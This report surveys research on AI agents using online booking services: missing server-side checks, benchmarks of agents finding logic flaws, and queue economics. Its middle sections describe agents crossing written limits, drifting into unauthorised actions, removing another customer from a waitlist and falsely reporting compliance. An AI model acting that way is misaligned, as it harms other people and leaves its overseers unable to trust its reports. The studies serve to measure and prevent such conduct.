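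Gadient and colleagues checked the servers behind 3,376 apps for six signs of poor set-up, such as unencrypted connections and leaked version numbers. One sign was a lack of access control, which they recorded when a server answered without requiring credentials. A studio's public timetable should be available without credentials, so the rate they found is weak evidence of how often booking checks are missing. Their follow-up 14 months later is more useful. Where they could compare software versions, they concluded that servers are "usually set up once and never touched again". If small booking systems are maintained as rarely, a missing check could remain for years.

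### Few rules but many applications

Liu and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 1% of the rules in database-backed web applications are on the page. If that count is right, it is odd that two-fifths of mobile apps have a mismatch.

The percentages differ partly because one is a share of rules and the other is the share of applications with at least one gap. Suppose each rule in an application has a 1% chance of lacking a server check. With *n* independent rules, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 rules, 45% for 60 and 87% for 200. In practice a careless developer tends to leave several gaps in the same program, so fewer applications would have a gap than the formula suggests, though the share could still be much higher than 1%.

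The two bodies of work also examined different kinds of software. The tally of rules covered mature open-source web applications, in which the same project usually contains both the page and the server code. Mendoza and Gu studied mobile apps, and they point out that checks in an app are hard to keep consistent with checks on the server because the app is a separate program, particularly when several apps share one server. Many booking vendors offer both a web page and an app, so they could have this problem too. The tally also counted only rules that developers had written down somewhere, so it could not include a rule that the owner had in mind but no programmer ever wrote.

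The studio's risk is the chance that at least one of the few rules it depends on has a gap. With four rules and a 1% chance of a gap in each, that would be about 4%. The risk is higher if booking windows and cancellation deadlines are less likely to get a server check than ordinary data rules are. At 10% for each rule, it would be 34%.

### Why ordinary scanners miss these flaws

A security scanner searches a program's code for patterns that would be wrong in any program. This works well for injection, because text typed by a stranger should never become part of a database command, but a missing ownership check has no pattern that would be wrong in every program.

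Suppose member 12 asks the studio's server to cancel booking 80, which belongs to someone else. The code confirms that she has logged in, finds the booking and deletes it. This is wrong only because the studio does not let members cancel each other's bookings. The same code would be correct on the receptionist's screen, since staff may cancel any booking.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on record *r*. Every application defines that relation for itself, so nobody can build the rule into a scanner in advance. A scanner can detect a login check, but it can't determine that the operation needed an ownership check instead. Whether a check is missing depends on the whole application rather than one line, because another part of the program may already have restricted the member to her own bookings.

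The team tested this on 30 access-control flaws that maintainers of 25 open-source web applications had already disclosed and fixed. Two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them. Semgrep issued 6,398 warnings on the flawed versions, but only 66 concerned the files or routes involved in the known flaws. A route is an address where the server accepts a particular kind of request, such as a cancellation.

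ABSENTIA, the team's own system, found 19 flaws. It directs AI agents to list all of an application's routes and examine them one by one. For each route, an agent states what the code should guarantee, looks for the lines that enforce it, and reports the route if it can describe a request that would break the guarantee. The system kept reporting two of the 19 flaws after the maintainers had fixed them, so a stricter count is 17. The same AI model, asked simply to audit each application, found 3. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps and usually stopped because it judged the audit complete. Making the model examine every route was enough to raise the score from 3 to 18, nearly all of the improvement.

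The method still leaves people with a lot to read. ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per application, and a human reviewer checked a sample of them and confirmed 42%. The method also needs the source code, which the booking vendor has but the gym doesn't.

The 30 flaws can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are, because the team chose every application for having one. The 25 projects do include pretix, which sells event tickets; Indico, which manages conferences; and Rallly, which schedules meetings, so booking-like software can have these flaws. If a survey of booking software used standard scanners, it could find almost no access-control flaws, and this would be weak evidence that the software was sound.

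### When the tester does not know the rule

Researchers have tried before to automate the search for such flaws. Mendoza and Gu drew on NoTamper, an earlier system for finding websites vulnerable to parameter tampering, in which a user sends the server values that the page would not allow. Duarte and colleagues describe work from 2010 that inferred a web application's intended rules by observing it as it ran. Academic work on flaws in transactions and workflows followed in 2014. These studies aimed to build detectors, so they can't show how common such flaws are in today's booking services.

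In the October 2026 benchmark *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested six AI agents on 132 business-logic flaws, which break a rule specific to one application. The flaws came from advisories published between January 2025 and March 2026. The team rebuilt each application in an isolated environment and disguised its name so that an agent could not just recall the published flaw. The agents had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, and worked once with access to only the running application and once with its source code as well. An attempt succeeded only if the agent produced the forbidden effect.

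The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. The most common reason for failure was that the agent never worked out the rule, which accounted for about 35% of the unsuccessful attempts. In one test, a collaborator with read-only access could obtain a software release that its owner had not yet published. An agent using GPT-5.4 without the source code reported four real defects in the application, but did not realise that the collaborator should not have been able to see the release.

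Client-side rules are easier to survey because an app that rejects an input shows what its developer meant to forbid. Mendoza and Gu could compare this with the server's behaviour. If neither the page nor the server contains the rule, a tester has to learn it from the business. This may bias the evidence toward rules that were written into the client but not the server, because researchers can count those gaps most easily.

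Flaws like the one at the gym seem to be among the easier to find. In the benchmark, agents did about 11 percentage points better on flaws that depended on linking a person to a record, and about 12 points worse on flaws in workflows. On a set of 20 flaws, restoring the disguised software's real name raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%. Agents often drew on what they already knew about a product, although this sometimes led them to look for an old flaw and miss the new one. Much less public information exists about a small vendor's private booking system, so the lower rate is probably the better guide for it.

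The 23% may understate what AI can find. The main test did not include the strongest models of October 2026, and when Yang and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra on ten of the hardest flaws, it refused all 20 attempts. Their scoring also ignored any real flaw other than the one under test, but an agent exploring a booking system might find others.

### What the figures imply for booking software

None of these studies drew a sample of booking, ticketing or appointment products, so any estimate for the long tail must use a rate measured in other software. The choice of rate greatly changes the estimate, as the table shows by applying four rates to a hypothetical population of 10,000 booking services.

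| Where the rate comes from | What it counts | Rate | Services out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 data, as given by Deng and colleagues | Broken access control | 3.74% | 374 |
| Travel apps in Mendoza and Gu | Possible mismatch between app and server | 22.4% | 2,240 |
| All apps in Mendoza and Gu | Possible mismatch between app and server | 45.6% | 4,562 |
| Live vibe-coded applications in Deng and colleagues | Broken access control | 64% | 6,400 |

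The highest estimate is 17 times the lowest, and the rows do not all describe the same flaw. A service that checks the owner of every booking but doesn't enforce its own opening time would belong only in the middle rows.

Many venues share each booking product, so the share of products with a flaw can differ from the share of venues affected. Even a proper survey of booking software could mislead if it counted the wrong one. In a hypothetical market of 10,000 venues, one large vendor serves 5,000 and 50 small vendors serve 100 each. If ten of the small vendors omit a check, the flaw affects about 20% of products and 10% of venues. If the large vendor omits it as well, those shares rise to about 22% and 60%.

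A random sample of 20 products would probably miss the large vendor and could not distinguish these two situations. A useful survey would start with the products that serve the most venues, test each booking rule separately with the vendor's permission, and weight the results by the number of venues using each product.

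## Controlled tests of agents that meet a rule

The agent in Melbourne used a gap left by a missing server check, but one incident cannot show how often other agents would do the same. Several research teams have measured something close to this by giving agents a task, putting a rule in the way, and repeating the trial hundreds or thousands of times. None of them used a real booking service. Because every trial put a rule between the agent and its goal, the measured rate of rule-breaking is probably much higher than the rate across everything agents do.

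### Tasks that an agent cannot finish within the rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in seven simulated organisations, including a retailer, a health system and a university. Each has a staff directory, internal documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, a well-meaning employee gives the agent an everyday job and leaves. Part of the job is off limits, such as a payment that still lacks approval or customers who have opted out of messages, and nobody is available to grant permission. The agent can either do most of the work, then stop and report back, or break the rule and finish.

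The team wrote three versions of each scenario. In one, the rule appears only in an internal document that the agent is told to consult as part of the task. In another, the employee states the same rule in the request. The third has no rule, to identify agents that are too cautious. The team ran every task that had a rule both with and without pressure to persist. The pressure was a set of standing instructions to complete the work, a sentence telling the agent not to leave it unfinished, and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. Each reminder included a notice that it did not come from the user. A program recorded a violation if the agent had changed the protected item, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

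The researchers tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, in a total of 13,968 runs. When the employee had stated the rule, the agents broke it in 4.7% of runs without pressure and 8.5% with pressure. When the rule was in the document, the rates were 32.2% and 43.6%.

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had received the text of the rule before it first used any of the organisation's work tools. An AI judge read a sample of 98 of these runs and found that the agent had written the rule in its reasoning in 87 of them. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule. In one scenario, Gemma 4 12B released a research payment without the required second signature when the requirement was in a procedure document, but withheld the payment through all six reminders when the user had stated the requirement.

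For a small service, the difference between stating a rule in a document and stating it in the request matters more than the effect of pressure. The studio's booking terms resemble the internal document, because someone other than the user wrote them and the user has no authority to waive them. A member could probably make her agent more careful by repeating the studio's terms in her request, but few would think to do so.

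*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher form of the same conflict. Agents carried out simulated security reviews for a client who had set written limits, and in all 30 tasks they could get the result the client asked for only by crossing those limits. Eight models made 1,440 attempts with the limits in place. In 227 attempts the agent submitted the result, which proved that it had crossed a limit. An AI judge read the remaining attempts and found 331 more in which the agent had crossed a limit. In 46 of these the agent had obtained the forbidden result but never submitted it, and in 285 it had crossed a limit without obtaining the result.

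Those figures add up to 558 crossings, or 39% of the attempts, but the judge flagged too many. A human expert reviewed 50 of its positive verdicts and upheld 36. If the same share of all 331 verdicts is right, about 240 of the hidden crossings were real and the overall rate was about a third. Anyone who looked only at the final result would still miss roughly half of the crossings. Similarly, a studio owner who sees an ordinary booking in the timetable can't tell what else the agent tried first.

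Caldwell and colleagues also wrote the limits in two styles, a casual note and a formal brief with numbered sections. The style did not significantly change the overall rate. Making terms and conditions look more official may therefore do little to restrain an agent, although 30 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Tasks with an allowed route

Most bookings do not force an agent to choose between failing and breaking a rule. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its limits, but that also offered unnecessary actions that looked helpful. They define "authorization drift" as an agent going beyond the data, tools, scope or time period its task allows, without being prompted to. They listed the unauthorised actions for each task in advance and counted a run as drifting if the agent took any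 of them.

In tests of 13 models over 25,207 runs, those that completed more than 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of their runs. In 86% of the tasks that the team analysed, at least one run finished without drifting, so the tasks rarely required it. The most common form of drift was reading more data than the job needed, which is less serious than changing someone else's record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read too much data in 45% of its runs and widened the task beyond what the user had asked for in 13%.

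The waitlist cancellation in Melbourne closely fits the study's category of "implicit red line", which Cao and colleagues use for a risky action that changes something or affects outsiders, and that a reasonable professional would confirm first even though nobody had forbidden it. The rates of 43% to 61% also count milder acts, such as opening an unneeded file, so they greatly overstate how often agents do anything comparable to removing a stranger from a queue.

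The task closest to a booking involved a scheduling poll. The user asked the agent to offer four meeting times, close the poll once at least four people had voted, and report the winner. Ten models tried this four times each. Half of the 40 runs completed the task, and 19 included at least one action from the prohibited list. In most of those 19, the agent looked up profiles of the people who had voted, and in 12 it sent calendar invitations in the user's name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent invitations on its first attempt and openly listed them as part of its completed work.

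Many users would like that, but a colleague invited to a meeting that the user had not yet confirmed might like it less. An agent with the same habits at the studio could reserve a second class as a fallback or join every waitlist that week. No rule would forbid this, but it would slightly inconvenience other members.

### Differences between models

The averages conceal very large differences, as the highest and lowest rates in the three tests show.

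| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, rule in a document, with pressure | GLM 5.3, 1.0% | gpt-oss-120b, 89.7% |
| Caldwell and colleagues, written limits | Trinity Large Thinking, 13.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 65.6% |
| Cao and colleagues, any drift | Llama 4 Maverick, 2.9% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 60.5% |

When Lee and colleagues tested 12 models without pressure, six broke the document rule in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. A service's exposure could therefore depend heavily on which models its customers use.

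In the last row, success and drift rose together across the 13 models, with a correlation of 0.86. This doesn't establish that more capable models behave worse, because an agent that makes little progress has few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, completed only 27% of its tasks. Comparing models of similar ability is more informative. In the security reviews, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the underlying work, yet it crossed the limits in 30% of attempts, against 66% for Sonnet. High ability is evidently compatible with good behaviour, though none of these studies can establish what produced it.

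The developers' own tests cover newer models and more ordinary computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes browser and office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. By default, OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user. With this policy, the rates fell to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%.

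In those tasks, models circumvented restrictions at a rate of 0.4% or less, with or without the policy, which looks very different from the results of Lee and colleagues. A separate test in the same report is closer to what happens when a class is full. OpenAI placed the agent in an office task just after it had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied message, and recorded whether it looked for another way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI adds that these were mostly low-stakes situations and that it had switched off other safeguards. A full class is also a low-stakes barrier, so 19% is probably a better guide to a booking site than 0.4%, at least for an agent without extra safeguards.

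Progress between models has not been steady. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned October release after the model took actions without permission in internal tests and failed to report accurately what it had done. In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a later model. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Similarly, the agents in Lee and colleagues' study wrote the rule down and then broke it.

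### Whether users can catch the problem

Agents often don't tell the user in their final report that they broke a rule. In Lee and colleagues' study, the AI judge classified the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent broke a rule under pressure that it had not broken without pressure. In 60 of them, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. In 67, it admitted the violation, often with a justification. In nearly all the others, it described its actions without mentioning that they were against the rules. The models that broke rules most often were also the least likely to admit it.

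Users could instead set limits beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

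One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

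| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Requests for approval per person |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| An AI reviewer, then the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant's written policy, then the participant | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The written policies did not improve protection and seem to have reduced it. After statistical adjustment, the policy group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The gap with the AI-reviewer group was about 15 points, but was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The policies reduced interruptions compared with approving everything, but they did not reliably save time, because people had to spend time writing the rules.

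The policies failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them for a decision during the day, and they approved two-thirds of those requests. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered, but participants wrote only 16 such rules.

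It is not clear why this group approved so much more than the others, who allowed 40% and 46% of the same actions. Some of the people most inclined to refuse may have chosen "never" and so not seen a request. That would raise the approval rate among the remaining requests, but it can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some later participants for the policy group alone.

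Not every approval was a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, and a participant could reasonably welcome something extra. In the policy group, all 31 people whom the system asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes. Of the 23 people asked about reading private messages, 17 also approved, which is harder to explain in this way.

This makes approval prompts look less dependable as a protection for other customers. Even the most careful arrangement let through two-fifths of the overreach, and participants in the study mostly risked their own money, files and privacy. By contrast, a member who approves removing someone else from a waitlist loses nothing and gains a place. The operator of a booking service also cannot control whether a customer's agent asks for approval or how the customer answers.

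### Rules that appear only as a missing button

In nearly all these tests, the agent could read a procedure, a client's limits or an error message. The only sign of the studio's client-side rule may be a missing button, so an agent that uses the API may see no sign of the rule. If the server accepts a booking eight days ahead, the agent has no evidence that it broke a rule.

The published rates describe agents that knew about a rule and overrode it, so they do not apply to agents that never see the rule. Those agents will carry out the request, so the share of early bookings could approach 100% among agents that request a date outside the window through the API. Better-behaved models would not help much, because an agent cannot obey a rule it has never seen. Lee and colleagues scored their runs on the principle that a tool's acceptance of a command does not make the command permitted. This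 is fair when the agent has been given the procedure, but much less fair when the server's response is the only evidence available.

The evidence suggests that agents obey a rule less often when it is less explicit. The gap between the request and the document is one example. OpenAI's report contains another, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the agent attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The agent often considered that the setting might be simulated, so both rates could differ in real use.

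Shayegani and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, gave agents that work through the screen 90 tasks that included contradictory and impossible goals. The agents tended to pursue a goal whether or not it was feasible or safe. They often worked out how to act without considering whether they should, and treated the user's request as sufficient justification. Added instructions reduced the problem but left a substantial risk. An agent searching for a booking button that the page has hidden faces a similar situation, although the study does not show how often it would switch from the page to the API.

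Safety training may also be less effective when an agent works through a screen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's finding that this was probably true of its standard training. Bird also used Opus 4.6. However, the finding came from tests with harmful requests, and a request to book a gym class is innocent.

Waiting often works on booking sites, unlike in these tests. If the studio opens booking on Tuesday at seven, an agent that knows this can wait until then. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios the approvers never came back, and under pressure an agent that chose to wait received another reminder. A full class is much closer to the tests, since nothing the agent can properly do will guarantee a place. Agents that know the rules may therefore cause less trouble over opening times than over full classes, where the person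 most likely to be harmed is another customer.

### Whether the tests provoke the violations

One fair objection is that researchers built these tests to make agents misbehave. Cao and colleagues accepted a task automatically only if agents had overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. An AI system revised 88% of the tasks at least once, with instructions to strengthen hints that agents had ignored. It could also add a vague requirement to give agents a reason to look for more information. The scheduling request includes a requirement of this kind, that the follow-up suit the team's familiarity and usual communication style, which gives the agent a reason to find out who the voters are. Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and say that it does not estimate how common drift is in normal use.

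In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), Jones, Zhang and colleagues altered harmless instructions until agents operating a computer did something damaging, and kept 117 successful examples. The collection shows what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because it contains only failures.

OpenAI's report gives some idea of how much stress tests can differ from everyday work. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees with GPT-6 Astra and found behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34, or 0.06%, compared with the 19% of stress-test runs in which the same model tried to get around a barrier. Milder problems, such as overstated success, appeared in about 14% of the replayed tasks. These tasks were engineers' work in simulated workspaces, and booking agents may behave differently.

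Lee and colleagues argue, conversely, that violation rates may be too low when measured without telling agents to persist. Developers commonly tell agents to continue until the task is done, and adding this kind of pressure raised violations in 21 of 24 combinations of model and rule position. Half of the runs that broke a rule only under pressure did so before the first reminder, when the agent had only its opening instructions to finish. Such instructions are realistic, since people want a booking agent because it keeps trying after they would have given up. The effect also varied with the kind of rule. For document rules, pressure added 22 percentage points to the rate of bypassing restrictions, but only about 3 points to the rate of leaking data, which could be due to chance.

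Both complaints can be right because they concern different quantities. If agents carry out *N* booking tasks, the expected number of violations is *N* × *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of tasks in which a rule blocks what the user wants and *r* is the share of those in which the agent breaks the rule. The sceptic objects that the tests set *q* close to 1, while Lee and colleagues object that tests without persistence underestimate *r*.

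The number of violations depends heavily on both *q*, the share of bookings that a rule gets in the way of, and how often agents break the rule in those cases. A hypothetical vendor whose customers' agents attempt 10,000 bookings a month can expect eight or nine violations a month if *q* is 1% and agents break the rule 8.5% of the time. If *q* is 20% and agents break the rule 43.6% of the time, it can expect 872. Nobody has published *q* for a booking service, but a vendor could estimate it from its own records by counting how often customers look for a place in a class that is full or not yet open.

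## Theory and experiments on first come, first served

An agent can obey all of a booking service's rules and still leave other customers with nothing. If booking for a studio's class opens at seven, a member's agent can wait until then and send one valid request before anyone else has pressed the button. The server is working correctly when this happens, because the studio's rule is to give places to whoever asks first. That rule seems fair only while everyone asking is a person.

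Economists have defended queues by arguing that effort shows who wants something most. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) cites earlier work in which waiting times "act as prices", provided that everyone finds waiting equally burdensome. That condition often fails, for example when a studio member is on shift as booking opens. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) considers a regulator who doesn't know how people's willingness to wait relates to how much of a burden waiting is for them, and who wants to do well even in the worst case. The best policy for that regulator is to hand out the goods at random, without making anyone wait. Agents weaken the case for queues further, because a member whose agent does the waiting has made hardly any effort.

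### Seekers, slots and a scalper

*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021, *American Economic Review*) is the main study of this problem in online booking. It is about scalpers, who use fast software to book free appointments and then sell them, as has happened with visa interviews at German consulates. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) describe the model and the experiment at length in a draft with the same title.

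In the model, an office offers *m* free slots to *n* seekers. Each seeker *i* places a private value *vᵢ* on getting a slot and doesn't mind which one. A scalper has no use for a slot but can pay a cost *c* to enter the market, and can invent false identities for nothing. The game has four steps:

1. The scalper decides whether to enter and, if so, announces a price *p*.
2. Each seeker either buys the scalper's service or applies directly.
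3. The scalper sees how many seekers have bought and chooses how many applications to send.
4. The system allocates the slots, and the scalper refunds any client who did not get one.

A seeker who gets a slot directly gains *vᵢ*, one who gets it through the scalper gains *vᵢ* − *p*, and one who gets nothing gains zero. A scalper who sells *k* slots earns *kp* − *c*.

Under first come, first served, which the paper calls the immediate system, the scalper is faster than every seeker and books all *m* slots at no extra cost. Direct applicants have no chance, so anyone who values a slot above *p* buys from the scalper. The scalper enters whenever the expected revenue covers *c*. To get around identity checks, the scalper books under false names, waits for clients, then cancels each booking and immediately rebooks the slot in a client's name.

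Suppose 50 applicants want 10 slots and value a slot at $1, $2 and so on up to $50. A scalper charging $40 sells to the ten who value a slot most and collects $400. Those ten gain $55 between them, and the other 40 applicants get nothing. If the office had drawn lots and no scalper had been involved, the applicants would have gained a total of $255 on average. Selling to the people willing to pay most raises the slots' total value to $455, but the scalper takes nearly all of it.

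Under batch allocation, the office collects applications for a period such as a day, accepts one per identity, and draws lots if there are more applicants than slots. With 50 applicants for 10 slots, each has a 20% chance whether she applies herself or pays the scalper to apply for her, so she has no reason to pay. If the scalper added 50 false names, everyone's chance would fall to 10%, including that of the scalper's own clients. The scalper couldn't pass a slot won under a false name to a client either, because cancelled slots go into the next day's draw. In equilibrium, nobody buys and the scalper stays out of the market.

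The model also has a worse equilibrium, in which a seeker who badly wants a slot may pay to stop a scalper from flooding the draw with false names. Seekers may expect the scalper to do this because one who has already paid to enter but has no clients loses nothing by it. In the paper's online appendix, Hakimov and colleagues show that, when slots are scarce, this cannot happen if entering costs more than 55% of the highest value any seeker could place on a slot, or $27.50 in the example. They thought a lower entry cost was unrealistic, but AI agents may make it more realistic by reducing the work of running such a business. Requiring a small deposit on each slot awarded removes the threat, because the scalper would lose the deposit on every false name.

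### Why speed and names both matter

Batch allocation works in the model because speed no longer matters and nobody can transfer a slot from one name to another. Hakimov and colleagues stress that both conditions are necessary.

If the studio fixed the name on each booking but still rewarded speed, a scalper could collect clients' names in advance and book for them the moment booking opens. Members who knew they could not book fast enough by hand would have a reason to pay. This is the closest case to an ordinary AI agent, which books in its user's own name and never needs to change it. The company supplying the agent is in effect selling speed. Competition between suppliers would probably keep the price well below what a lone scalper could charge, but members without an agent would still lose. Checking membership cards at the door would not help them, because the name on the booking would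 match the person who arrives.

If the studio allocated places by lottery but let winners transfer them, a scalper who entered 9,950 false names against 50 real applicants could expect to win 9.95 of the 10 places. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, point to lotteries for major sporting events, where organisers cannot always check identities at the gate and scalpers flood the draw with entries. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports that the researchers do not expect the batch system to work where checking identities is too burdensome.

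Hagenbach and Kübler explain that releasing slots at secret or random times increases software's advantage, because software, unlike people, can watch a page all day.

### Ten places and fifty applicants

The same arithmetic applies without resale. In this example, 50 members each want one of 10 places, all agents are equally fast, and every agent is faster than every person.

| Members with an agent | First come, first served: chance with an agent | First come, first served: chance by hand | Batch allocation: chance for everyone |
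|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% on average | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 25 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| All 50 | 20% on average | – | 20% |

When five members have agents, they take five places and leave five for the other 45. Once ten have agents, a member booking by hand has no chance. If she gets an agent too, her chance rises to ten in eleven. Everyone else who books by hand has the same incentive. If they all get agents, the average chance returns to 20%, the same as when nobody had one, and at $5 a month each, the members would be spending a total of $250 a month.

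In the bottom row, first come, first served resembles a lottery only because the example assumes equal speed. If ten of the 50 pay for a faster agent, those ten get every place. Hakimov and colleagues compare the problem they study with high-frequency trading, where firms spent enormous sums on faster connections and other economists proposed batch auctions to end the race for speed.

Drawing lots would end the race for the studio too, but it wouldn't stop members from asking for slots they barely want. In the model, every seeker has a real use for a slot and no one cancels in equilibrium, but real members' agents could enter every draw with almost no effort. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in hiring, where employers receive far more applications and find it harder to choose because applying has become easier.

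Agents could greatly reduce attendance at the class. Suppose the 50 keen members each have a 90% chance of attending if they win, and agents also enter 150 other members who each have a 10% chance. A keen member's chance of a place falls from 20% to 5%, and only three of the ten winners turn up on average, down from nine. The studio would need to limit how many draws a member can enter each week, or penalize members who win a place and don't use it.

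### The laboratory experiment

Hakimov and colleagues tested the model with 240 participants at the Technical University of Berlin. They formed 40 groups, each with one scalper and five seekers, and kept the groups together for 40 rounds. Each round had four slots and either three or five active seekers. A computer drew each seeker's value for a slot at random between 50 and 100 points. Entering the market cost the scalper 150 points, and the scalper chose a price between 15 and 85.

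The groups played five rounds of each combination of system and demand, then repeated the whole sequence. The table shows the results from the repeat, when everyone had already used both systems. The payoffs with five seekers are divided by 0.8 because only four of the five could get a slot.

| System | Active seekers | Scalpers who entered | Seekers' average payoff, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
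| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | 55 |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | 69 |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | 74 |

Scalpers made money only under first come, first served with five seekers, where they averaged 22.8 points a round. Under the batch system with five seekers, they entered 137 times over the whole experiment and made a profit only twice, of 15 points each time. Many had to learn that entering was unprofitable. In the first round of that treatment, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered, and in the last round six did.

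The result is unlikely to be due to scalpers tiring of entering, even though all sessions used first come, first served before the batch system. Scalpers started entering again when first come, first served returned halfway through.

With five seekers, both systems ended up allocating about 90% of the slots, but under the batch system seekers kept the value of the slots instead of losing part of it to a scalper. With three seekers, the batch system also left fewer needed slots unfilled, about 5% compared with 15% to 20% under first come, first served.

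Seekers were more reluctant to buy than the theory predicts. Under first come, first served, they refused a price below their own value in 24% of cases with five seekers and 26% with three, giving up an average of 16 and 18 points respectively. Some may have hoped that the scalper would leave a slot free. Hakimov and colleagues think many were trying to discourage high prices or keep the scalper out of later rounds. These refusals partly explain why scalpers earned 22.8 points instead of the predicted 70 or so.

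An AI agent might not join such a boycott. If its user has told it to get an appointment for under $50, it may pay $40. Scalpers could then earn closer to what the model predicts. The experiment did not test this, because no one in it used an agent.

### When each customer has an agent

Besides differing from people in speed and effort, agents have to deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Two of the paper's simulated settings involve bookings.

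In one experiment, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. To fit one in by the deadline, an agent had to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the displaced patient. A case counted as a joint success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The teams had 17 to 52 agents, which could exchange messages and read shared patient notes. In half of the 24 scenarios, each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, and in the rest, the facts came out over two to five calls.

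| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts over several calls: coordinator | Facts over several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

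The coordinator did better in every comparison, though for GPT-5.6 Terra the difference almost vanished when the facts came in one call. For every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, teams that couldn't send messages but could still read the shared notes did at least as well as the messaging teams.

The agents often failed because none of them acted. In 80% of the cases where Claude Opus 5's team failed a patient whose facts had come over several calls, at least one agent had all of the facts by the end. The team tended to book the patient on a later day instead of moving routine appointments. The agent in Melbourne, by contrast, removed a stranger to help its user. The clinic wanted agents to move other people's appointments and the gym did not, so a service can't expect an agent to guess its preference.

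Clear instructions raised the team's joint success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Claude Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers told every agent not to give an urgent patient an alternative in place of a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. The coordinator scored lower, at 84.3% and 74.2%, but apparently did not have the same instructions, so the results do not show that a well-instructed team is better than a well-instructed coordinator. A real clinic could give its own agents such instructions but could not be sure that patients' agents would follow them.

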